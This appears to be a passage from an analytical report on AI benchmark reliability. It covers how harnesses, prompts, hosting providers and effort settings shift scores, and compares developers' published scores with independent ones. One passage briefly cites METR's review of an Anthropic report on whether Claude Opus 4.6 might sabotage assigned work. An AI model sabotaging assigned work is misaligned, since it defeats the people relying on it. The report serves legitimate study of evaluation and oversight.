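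### Prompt wording and worked examples

The widest evidence on prompts comes from comparisons gathered from many papers. In *Can LLMs Help Uncover Insights about LLMs?*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to extract 18,127 test results for GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Pro from 1,737 papers released in 2023 and 2024. Two papers usually differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, so Park and colleagues looked for pairs of results within a single table that shared the model, dataset and measure and differed only in the prompt.

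Adding worked examples to a step-by-step prompt raised the score by a median of 3.0 points, and the middle half of the pairs gained between 0.4 and 9.2 points. Whether the prompt had any examples seemed to matter more than how many it had. Asking the model to think step by step raised the score by a median of only 1.3 points without examples and 0.9 with them, but the gain varied widely by subject, averaging 14.6 points in mathematics and 1.0 in sorting texts into categories. Step-by-step prompting also lowered some scores, and almost a third of those losses came on tasks that require expert knowledge. Researchers may be more likely to publish a comparison when the prompt made a difference, so the typical effect could be smaller than these figures.

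Half of the 18,127 records had no shot count, and 30% had no prompting method. Two doctoral students checked 40 records against the papers and found the shot count correctly recorded in 95% of them, so most of the blanks are probably details that the papers left out. Outside researchers testing a company's model presumably wrote most of these papers, so the figures are weak evidence about developers' own reports.

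Smaller models may depend more on examples than larger ones. In an unfinished research note, Somani (2024) recommended testing large models with zero to two examples, but found that smaller models benefited from more.

It is less clear how much of this applies to the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026. Park and colleagues left them out because there were too few published results. Since reasoning models write out their steps unprompted, asking them to do so should add little. Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model, on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference of about twelve questions, and repeated runs with identical settings varied about as much. Epoch AI concludes that wording typically has little effect on modern reasoning models in simple benchmarks. That is plausible, but the test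 covered one model and one benchmark, and it was too small to reliably detect an effect of three points. The effects seen in older models have probably shrunk on multiple-choice tests, but they could still affect a comparison between two models a few points apart.

### Harnesses for programming tasks

The effects are larger when a model has to carry out a task over many steps. In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to repair 500 faults from real software projects. Epoch AI reports that changing only the harness altered scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to The Decoder's news article on the analysis, *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, the comparison involved three harnesses and the scores ranged from roughly 55% to 72%.

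One harness may provide a file editor, while another requires the model to do everything with typed commands. A model that loses half its attempts to failed edits will repair fewer faults, even if it analyzes the program equally well in both harnesses.

Even the interface that connects the harness to the model can affect scores. OpenAI has reported gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer Responses interface. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a difference of 23 points between its own interface and the common standard on tau-bench, a test in which a second model plays the user. Both companies benefit when customers use their interfaces, so their figures need checking. However, the events on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026 suggest that effects of this size are possible.

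### The low scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. A model receives a grid of coloured squares and a list of permitted actions, and has to work out what the actions do and how to win. The score depends on how many actions the model needs on each level compared with the median among people who completed it. A score of 100% means that the model finished every level of every game in no more actions than the median. Anyone can play the 25 public games, but official scores come from a "semi-private" set that ARC Prize does not publish.

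ARC Prize tested all models with the same plain harness and general instructions. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the organization wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not the ingenuity of people who build software for a particular task. A test with Duke University supported this approach, as Claude Opus 4.6 with a handmade harness scored 97.1% on a game the harness's builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

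In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-3. Two weeks later, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored a record 30.2%, though ARC Prize had time to test it at only one effort setting (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). Sol's result puzzled OpenAI because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and beaten much longer video games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to two features of the official harness.

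First, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and inferences behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Second, the harness deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so in a long game Sol also lost the record of its early moves.

OpenAI ran the public games again in a harness that kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, which summarises a long conversation so the model can continue from the summary. Sol scored 38.3% on these games, up from 13.3%, and wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%. The figures cover both changes together, so they do not show how much each contributed.

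A third harness produced a far higher score with the same model and the same public games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had Sol write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened in the game and use it to plan. Sol scored 95.35%. Part of the gain may come from reruns, because Zeng and colleagues used a higher effort setting to rerun every game that scored below 80 and kept the better result. They also developed their method for a benchmark whose public games anyone can study. Even so, the same model's scores ranged from 13% to 95%, so a report of Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 means little unless it names the harness.

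In response, François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepted general settings that every customer can use, according to statements quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but considered this tolerable if testers report the settings and the cost.

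The article's headline comparison put Sol's 38.3% above Opus 5's 30.2%, but OpenAI had measured Sol on the public games with its own harness, while ARC Prize had measured Opus 5 on the semi-private games. There is no simple way to convert scores between the two sets. ARC Prize considers the public games harder and expects lower scores on them, yet Sol scored higher on them in the official harness.

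### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it in two harnesses on the semi-private games. The standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. One of Astra's notes read "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", meaning that on turn 5 the player was at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. The other harness, called the provider adapter, uses the memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize could not read, and compacted the conversation when it became long.

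ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at all six effort settings:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, Astra scored higher at the "none" effort setting than it did at maximum effort in the standard harness. Changing the effort setting moved its score by 45 points in the standard harness but only about three with the adapter. Presumably Astra needs less reasoning with the adapter because it keeps its earlier conclusions and doesn't have to reconstruct the game every turn. The adapter scores are also close to the maximum, which leaves little room for them to differ. Astra scored lower at low effort than at "none", which may be partly chance because ARC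 Prize uses a single run.

The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, while the one that scored 62.7% cost about $26,000. The adapter used 49% fewer tokens across the public and semi-private games that Astra solved with both harnesses at the same effort setting.

Many news stories then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the first score came from the adapter and the second from the standard harness, and notes that TNW's own launch coverage had made the same mistake. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, 55 points more than Sol. The mixed comparison shows a gain of 92 points, 37 of which come from testing Astra in a more helpful harness.

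Astra's progress over Sol was therefore very large, but the popular figure overstated it by two thirds. A fair comparison using the adapter would need a score for Sol on the same semi-private games. OpenAI's 38.3% suggests Sol would have gained a lot, but it comes from the public set and OpenAI's own version of the harness.

### Which harness gives the better answer

There is a good case for the adapter, because OpenAI uses retained reasoning and compaction in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex, and other companies can turn them on in their own products. OpenAI also trained its models to work with their earlier reasoning available. A test that repeatedly removes this reasoning is a poor measure of what Astra can do for a customer or an attacker. A regulator who relied on the official July scores would have thought Sol about a quarter as capable as Opus 5 at these games, although two ordinary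 settings might have closed much of the gap.

However, the adapter tests each model differently because each developer designs its own way of storing reasoning and shortening conversations. A difference between two adapter scores may therefore come from the models, from these features or from both. A developer could raise its score by improving how it shortens conversations, without changing the model. Outsiders also cannot read the stored reasoning, which makes it harder to see how the model reached its result. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it gives every company the same interface, and because ARC Prize believes a truly general AI should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

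Identical test software can still favour some companies' models. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize tested Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's already offered. If it did, the July comparison with Opus 5 was less equal than the common harness suggests. A plain harness also favours models that write good notes over models that keep their useful conclusions in private reasoning, and that difference may have little to do with skill at the games.

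ARC Prize now reports both scores and labels them, which seems right. The standard score suits like-for-like comparisons, and the adapter score is closer to what a safety rule should consider, because the danger from a model depends on what people can do with it. Neither score is an upper limit on what the model can do. In a separate test with a harness that let it run code, Astra built maze solvers and planning programs. ARC Prize treats that result as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

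Labels can easily get lost when others reuse the numbers. ARC Prize's *Results* lists ARC-AGI-3 scores in a single column, with 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6. The GPT-6 figure matches the adapter result. Anyone who copied the column into their own table would repeat the error that TNW corrected.

### Companies that serve the same open model

Most testers of open-weight models pay a company to run the model on its servers. Epoch AI tested five open models through different companies on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test where random guessing would score 25%. It kept everything else the same and averaged four runs. Every model's score varied by company. The chart reproduced by The Decoder shows the widest gap for GLM-4.6, which scored around 80% through some of the 15 companies and below 40% through others.

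The model scored lower on the weaker servers partly because of service failures. Some services rejected excess requests, and others returned empty answers or cut them off before the advertised limit. Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and then counted it as a wrong answer, so the 40-point gap measures reliability as well as answer quality. For the scores it normally publishes, Epoch AI tries to remove such errors first. Not every tester does this, and some deliberately count failures as wrong answers. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, tasks count as incorrect if a model could not produce a full set of outputs.

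The intermediary that Epoch AI used did not pass the correct effort setting for gpt-oss to Amazon's service, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort. This fault produced no error message, and a tester could have published the result as a high-effort score without noticing. The faulty BM25 and matrix factorisation baselines in the older audits were similar, because repeating the test would have produced the same poor score.

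Epoch AI found more of these problems with newer models, because companies need time to correct their software after a release. Developers and journalists also most want to compare a new model with its rivals during this period. A developer that tests an open competitor through an unreliable service in the week after the competitor's release may report a misleadingly large lead in good faith.

### Changed rankings

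If a better harness added ten points to every model's score, it would change absolute scores but not rankings. It would affect a rule with a fixed threshold, such as 50%, but not a comparison with a reference model in the same harness. The comparison changes only if the set-up helps one model more than the other. Suppose model B leads model A by *g* points, and a new set-up adds *a* points to A's score and *b* points to B's. The lead becomes *g* + *b* − *a*, and A overtakes B if *a* is larger than *g* + *b*.

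Results from December 2026 show very unequal gains. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on that year's results, gives standard scores for three leading models and adapter scores for two of them. For the third, Claude Fable 5.2, ARC Prize's list gives 97.7%, well above the model's standard score of 81.2%, so the higher figure is probably its adapter score.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Gain |
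|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (probably) | 16.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

Fable leads Astra by 10.9 points in the standard harness. If the inference is right, the adapter adds 13.2 points more to Astra's score than to Fable's, so Astra leads by 2.3 points when both use it. Anthropic and OpenAI could then each cite an ARC Prize score to claim the best model on ARC-AGI-3.

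The change of leader deserves less weight than the shrinking gaps. In the standard harness, 31 points separate first and last. With the adapter, less than three points separate the three models, and the earlier version of Astra varied by slightly more than that between effort settings. The order at the top with the adapter could therefore be due to chance or a small difference in settings. Argon looks far weaker than Fable in the standard harness and practically equal to it with the adapter. That difference would matter a great deal if Argon's developer had to show that its model was no more capable than Fable.

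Effort settings can change which model scores higher, even within one harness. Opus 5's official score of 30.2% is higher than the first Astra's score at low effort in the standard harness but less than half its score at maximum effort. A table that labels the Astra result only "GPT-6 Astra, standard harness" could therefore show either model ahead, depending on the effort setting it omits.

The programming results are less conclusive. Changing the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15, but the same harness may have helped both, so it is unclear whether the two models ever swapped places. Epoch AI finds that harnesses affect weaker models more. If this is generally true, a better harness narrows the gap between a strong model and a weak one. A rule that depends on a margin of several points could then give different results under different harnesses,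 even if the models stay in the same order.

To tell which of two models is stronger when their scores differ by a few points, an evaluator would need to run both in several reasonable setups and see whether the same one stays ahead.

### How often developers exploit the freedom

These experiments show how much a score can change with the test setup, but they don't measure how often developers choose a setup because it makes their model look better. The published cases are also a poor guide to the typical size of the effect. The best-known ones are famous because the change was so large, and OpenAI investigated ARC-AGI-3 after an embarrassing result. A developer that found a harness made no difference would have had little reason to write about it.

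A large gap is not evidence of bad faith. As TNW notes, the adapter uses documented features that any developer can call, and ARC Prize published both scores on the day Astra launched. A company could have made this choice to get an accurate picture of its model or only to get the highest score. To estimate how much developers' choices raise their published scores, researchers have to compare many of those scores with independent ones for the same models.

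## Developers' scores compared with independent scores

If developers choose test setups that favor their models, their published scores should be higher than independent scores for the same models. The difference is about one point on one well-known science benchmark and averages about five points across a wider mix of benchmarks, where individual results can differ by far more. These gaps don't prove that developers exaggerate, because an independent tester can also get a score that is too low.

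### Eight models on GPQA Diamond

The best evidence in developers' favour comes from Epoch AI, which compared their published scores on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond with its own results. For each of eight developers, it used the model that had scored highest in Epoch's tests.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Gap | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
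| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

The average gap is +0.7 points, or +1.1 points without Mistral. Mistral had not published a GPQA score for its model, so Epoch AI used a third party's result that the company had endorsed. None of the eight gaps is statistically significant, and Epoch AI concludes that systematic overestimation is rare. It also found no sign that developers had raised their scores by majority voting. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes the agreement between developers' scores and its own as fortunate, since public versions of the test differ in prompt and temperature.

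However, the comparison could easily have missed a modest exaggeration. The standard error for Claude Opus 4.1 is 3.2 points, so the test would have flagged Anthropic's score only if it was more than 6 points too high. Even for Grok 4, whose score Epoch AI measured most precisely, the threshold was about 4 points.

The standard errors are also too large for comparing a developer's score with Epoch AI's. Most of the uncertainty in a GPQA score comes from the choice of questions, since another 198 questions of the same kind might be slightly easier for every model. That uncertainty matters when estimating how much science a model has mastered. But the developer and Epoch AI used the same questions, so an easy question raises both scores, and only the variation between runs affects the difference. Comparing the answers question by question could detect much smaller gaps, but it would require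 the developer's individual answers as well as its total. Epoch AI also treats its own score as exact, which makes its test slightly too strict and offsets part of the error from using large standard errors.

Six of the seven scores from developers are higher than Epoch AI's. If errors in either direction were equally likely, six or more would be too high about one time in sixteen. This is weak evidence of a small upward bias, and a bias of one point would affect only very close decisions.

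This result may not extend to other models or benchmarks, because Epoch AI tested only one model per developer on one benchmark, GPQA. Epoch AI warns that results may differ on other benchmarks. We would also expect good agreement on GPQA because the model only has to answer multiple-choice questions, which requires only a simple harness.

### The matched-pair study

*Close, But How Close?* (Donahue, 2026) paired developers' scores with independent scores for the same model on the same benchmark, covering 15 benchmarks. Donahue did the work as a fellow at SPAR, an AI safety research programme, and SPAR's *How We Built This* describes the method. The data came from three public collections: 2,315 self-reported scores from the website LLM Stats, 5,031 scores from Artificial Analysis' own tests, and 353 scores from Epoch AI, about half of them reported by developers. These yielded only 194 usable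 pairs, mainly because most benchmarks appeared in just one collection.

The collections use different names for the same model, such as "GPT-5 (high)" and "gpt-5-high". A language model grouped the names and rated its confidence in each match from 0 to 1. It reconsidered any match rated below 0.85 three more times, and the match counted only if all three attempts agreed. Benchmarks went through the same process, which was meant to avoid matching different tests, such as the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a mathematics contest.

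Each pair then received a grade: Gold if the model, benchmark and test method were the same, Silver if it was uncertain whether one of these matched, and Bronze if the methods were explicitly different. Donahue discarded pairs with different models or benchmarks and flagged extreme gaps separately because they might be data-entry errors.

On average, the developers' scores were 5.0 points higher than the independent scores (95% confidence interval: 3.5 to 6.6). American and Chinese developers did not differ significantly, though the project's website gives two p-values for that comparison, 0.29 and 0.13.

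The interval published by SPAR also gives a rough idea of how much individual gaps vary. It extends about 1.5 points on either side of the average, or 1.96 standard errors. The standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of pairs, so

standard deviation ≈ (1.52 / 1.96) × √194 ≈ 11 points.

If the gaps followed a bell curve, the independent score would be higher in about a third of the pairs, and the developer's score would be at least 16 points higher in about a sixth. These shares are approximate because the actual distribution has a longer tail on the side where developers' scores are higher.

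Large gaps in opposite directions can produce a small average gap. Suppose the published scores of four models are 14 points too high, 9 too low, 3 too high and 4 too low. The average error is +1 point, but a comparison of the first two models overstates the first one's lead by 23 points. If every score were five points too high, comparisons between models would not be affected. For a rule that compares a new model with a reference model, the spread of the errors therefore matters more than their average. If the gaps in Donahue's data are independent, the difference between two developers' scores has a typical error of about 16 points.

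That figure is probably too pessimistic about developers, because the gaps also include the independent testers' errors and any mistakes in matching. The project's own audit lists 27 problems with its method. The most serious include a bias towards reasoning models when choosing between versions of a model, rules of thumb for converting scores to a common scale, and arbitrary limits for outliers. A single language model, Gemini 3 Flash, verified the matches. It had to judge whether the test methods matched even where a record did not describe them, and public records usually lack such details. The pairs also share models and benchmarks, so the confidence interval is probably too narrow.

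The website is also inconsistent about the main result. Its example of the method is MiMo-V2-Flash, which scored 83.7% on GPQA Diamond according to its developer and 83.5% according to Artificial Analysis. The website describes this 0.2-point gap as typical of the overall average, even though that average is 5.0 points. The study is reasonable evidence that published scores tend to be higher than independent ones, but the size of the gap is uncertain and its cause is unknown.

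Published scores seem to put models in roughly the right order. LLM Stats' *Coding claims vs hard evidence* compares developers' programming scores with independent benchmarks and user votes for 49 models, and reports a correlation of 0.79. But adding ten points to every published score would not change the correlation, so it does not measure bias shared by all developers.

### How often organisations disagree

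The database behind Evaluation Cards is much larger, but 98.2% of its 49,865 model-benchmark pairs have results from only one party. That party is often not the developer, since much of the data comes from leaderboards. Reuel and colleagues put the share that only developers had reported at 15.1% for benchmarks in which models act on their own, 12.5% for general benchmarks and 0.8% for safety benchmarks. The 15.1% figure is the most troubling because the choice of harness can change scores so much on those benchmarks.

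Reuel and colleagues give two figures for how often parties disagree by more than 5%. One is 51.9%, or 94 of the 181 groups in which several organisations had reported the same measure for the same model and benchmark. The other is 7.2%, which they describe as a share of the pairs with results from several parties. There are about 900 such pairs, so 7.2% would be 65 cases rather than 94. The figure fits much better as the same 94 cases divided by about 1,300.

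The larger denominator probably includes all groups with more than one report, even those whose reports all came from the same organisation. Those groups cannot show a disagreement between organisations, so including them makes disagreement look rarer. The 51.9% figure better measures how often two organisations get different results when both report the same thing.

The percentage does not mean that half of all developers' scores are wrong, because some disagreements may be between two third parties. It also does not show whose score was higher. The 5% limit does not account for chance. On an AIME test with 30 questions, getting two more right raises the score by 6.7 points, enough to count as a disagreement. The 181 groups are also not a random sample, since organisations choose which models and benchmarks to test.

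### Government tests of DeepSeek and Z.ai models

Government tests allow closer comparisons because the testers describe their methods in more detail. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the federal standards agency, which now calls it CAISSI. In spring 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model (CAISI, 2026). The table compares CAISI's results with DeepSeek's own scores, as listed by the research firm SemiAnalysis.

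| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro, developer's score | DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI's score | Claude Opus 4.6, CAISI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 90.1% | 90% | 91% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.6% | 74% | 79% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | – | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | – | 46% | 63% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (computer security) | – | 32% (estimated) | 46% |

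CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA score, partly to check that it had set up the model correctly. On SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark, CAISI's score for the model was almost seven points lower than DeepSeek's. CAISI notes that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompt, harness and token limit, so the gap isn't good evidence that DeepSeek exaggerated. The source of a baseline still matters, because comparing DeepSeek's own 80.6% with CAISI's 79% for Claude Opus 4.6 would put DeepSeek slightly ahead, whereas Claude was five points ahead when CAISI tested both.

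The choice of benchmarks made a larger difference. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's set it was closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. V4 Pro did much worse than Claude on the last three benchmarks in the table, which DeepSeek's report did not include. Every score DeepSeek published could therefore be accurate even though the report gave too favourable an impression of the model.

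CAISI had committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, so it did not pick them to make DeepSeek look bad. PortBench is also secret, so its tasks are unlikely to have been in anyone's training data. But outsiders can't check it, and CAISI created it. CAISI also belongs to a government with an obvious interest in how American and Chinese models compare. Its estimate of an eight-month lag is more informative than DeepSeek's selection, but it still depends on which abilities CAISI tested and how it weighted them.

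The Chinese company Z.ai's individual scores for its model GLM-5.2 also held up better than its claim about the model's rank. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI reproduced the company's scores on GPQA Diamond and the 2026 AIME, and agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for programming. But Z.ai had also placed the model's programming ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, significantly below even the older Claude Opus 4.6.

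CAISI could not compare its results with Z.ai's for the abilities that matter most to safety rules, because Z.ai had published no benchmark scores for cyberattacks, safeguards or resistance to hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in the material a model reads. Most matched comparisons therefore test the accuracy of scores that developers chose to advertise. They provide little evidence about scores meant to show that a model is below a dangerous level, which developers have an incentive to keep low.

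### When the independent score is too low

Developers know how to get good results from their models, and outsiders may not. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics using a prompt from Z.ai that asked for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. Without this prompt, the scores were 5–10% lower. A tester who used a generic prompt could have made Z.ai's figures look inflated. Epoch AI found that prompt wording made little difference to one modern reasoning model's scores on GPQA, but CAISI's result suggests that this may not be true of other tests.

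To avoid underestimating open models, CAISI also ran them on its own servers with the settings the developers recommended, and checked that its compressed version of GLM-5.2 performed as well as expected. Smaller organisations may not have the hardware to run these models themselves. If they pay another company to do it, the service may be faulty, as Epoch AI found with some providers.

The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI had more limited access when they tested the ability of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 to carry out cyberattacks, before anyone could download the model. Because of how Moonshot hosted it, they could run only a selection of tests (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Their overall estimate of Kimi K3's cyber ability came from one benchmark, ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks based on security flaws in the Chrome browser. This estimate was less certain than their estimates for other models.

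They also had Kimi K3 attempt a simulated attack on a company network ten times. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, but completed the whole attack once. An evaluator who ran only three of those attempts would have had a 70% chance of missing that success. How capable the model looks therefore depends on how many attempts the evaluator can run.

Government scores can also differ from each other. The joint report gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench, while CAISI's own assessment from the same month gives 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9. The difference is small, but larger than one would expect from chance alone if the standard error captured all the variation. Türkoğlu's advice that a third-party score needs a proper description of how the tester obtained it also applies to governments.

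For closed models, evaluators also need the developer's cooperation. CAISI tested leading American models with their outer layer of safeguards switched off, because the public versions would have refused some tasks. It did not remove the safeguards trained into the models, so its results may still understate what someone could do with an unrestricted copy.

### Money and dependence

An evaluator that relies on a developer for income or access may hesitate to publish an unwelcome result. Epoch AI built a mathematics benchmark with OpenAI's funding, and *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues that the deal undermined the conditions for trustworthy benchmarking.

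Epoch AI's conflict of interest is a good reason to look for a second measurement, since Epoch AI also produced the most reassuring evidence about developers' scores. The GPQA comparison does not depend on Epoch AI alone, because researchers at New York University created the questions and CAISI has since reproduced two Chinese developers' scores on the same benchmark.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that a separate body accredit and fund evaluators to break such ties. It argues that safety claims still rely entirely on tests by the company or by evaluators the company has selected. "Entirely" is too strong, since the government has tested models from DeepSeek and Z.ai, but CAISI could download those without asking because they were open. Developers usually decide who can test their unreleased models.

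### What METR could verify

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how much an evaluator's conclusions depend on access. In the reports, Anthropic argues that its models pose little risk, and benchmark scores are only part of its evidence.

In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the work people gave it. METR received an unredacted copy and other material, and found that the report generally presented the evidence clearly, but it objected to the strength of the reasoning in several places. METR (2026) then reviewed Anthropic's report on the risks of automating AI research, again using non-public material. In its updated review, METR questioned Anthropic's survey evidence because earlier studies had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. It also said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could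 greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had much less information for their later *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which relied only on the company's internal report. They could check whether the report's conclusions followed from the evidence it presented, but could not independently verify that the evidence was accurate or complete. Anthropic could have redacted or blocked their review but did neither, and they changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. Still, if a company can block a review, the published ones may not be a fair sample of what evaluators think.

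In October 2026, Anthropic began to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. METR drew on extensive internal data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) and agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the models in question was low. But unlike Anthropic, METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. A safety rule needs to reveal such disagreements because the threshold is supposed to prompt action before the risk becomes high.

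Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from the accompanying assessment, saying that publishing it could help other developers make faster progress. METR was allowed to say that material had been redacted and whether the redactions mattered to its findings, so readers at least know what they are being asked to take on trust.

Redactions can be less extensive than this. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that, except where noted, no redacted information had been important to its conclusions. The later study needed more sensitive information because it concerned the speed of Anthropic's own research. Secrecy may therefore be hardest to avoid for rules that depend on the pace of AI progress.

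### The case for moving measurement to third parties

Some developers now support outside assessment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that evaluators with deep access can tell the public about risks when the underlying information is too sensitive to publish. Anthropic wants evaluators to have expertise in testing leading models, hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. These conditions are sensible, but unless a law guarantees access, an evaluator still depends on the company for permission to see its systems, however the evaluator is funded.

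A third party can also fix problems that don't involve dishonesty. It can run competing models in the same harness, choose the benchmarks before seeing the results, and include benchmarks a developer would prefer to leave out. In the DeepSeek case, doing this changed the conclusion far more than repeating the GPQA test did.

There is less agreement on whether the tests should be public. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, calls for public, standardised testing tools because the ability to check AI systems is falling behind what those systems can do. Taylor, who now runs an AI company, set up the US centre that became CAISI. Public tests let anyone find mistakes, but developers can also train their models on them. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reports that NIST's platform instead uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. This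 protects the questions but makes errors harder for outsiders to find. Using both kinds of test seems better than using either alone, because testers can check their setup of a model against the developer's public scores, as CAISI did when it reproduced GPQA results, and then use secret tests to see whether the ability extends to new problems.

Independent evaluations can also come too late for a rule that requires safeguards at launch. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is dated 22 days after the model's release, and the first results for Kimi K3 appeared seven days after its release. That is quick for a detailed evaluation. To have results by launch, the evaluator would need the model beforehand, and any change the developer made between the evaluation and launch could make the results out of date. Expert evaluators are also scarce, so governments could not examine every model this way.

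The most important objection to using independent scores in a safety rule is that they are often lower than developers' scores, and a regulator may miss a dangerous model if a score is too low. Suppose safeguards become mandatory at 60%, the developer gets 63%, and an independent evaluator with a weaker harness gets 58%. Replacing the developer's score with the independent one would remove the requirement for safeguards, even though the developer has already shown that the model can score 63%. A regulator that gets two such results should find out what the developer did differently before accepting the lower one.

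## Disputed scores at individual model launches

Independent tests can show that a developer's score differs from what others get, but they seldom show why. In a few disputed launches, outsiders worked out what the developer had done, and the developer usually replied. These cases are a biased sample because they were discovered when someone had saved an old copy of a web page, read a caption closely or repeated a test, and nobody does that for every launch. They show how a comparison can go wrong, but the matched scores that Epoch AI and Donahue collected are better evidence of how often it does.

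### Revised figures in the GPT-6 Astra post

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 in a post with 40 rows of benchmark results. It published the post shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time, withdrew it, and restored it later that afternoon. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page and found that five metrics had changed by about 5:20 p.m. Some had changed again by the next day. The last column of the table comes from a later version of the post, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

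| | 3 Sept., 2:23 p.m. | 3 Sept., about 5:20 p.m. | 4 Sept. | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% | 87.8% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% | 83% |
| OpenAI's own version of ExploitBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |

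OpenAI would not disclose why it had withdrawn the post, but said the reason was unrelated to the benchmark figures. It told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, the harness and the run. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of how the available models perform.

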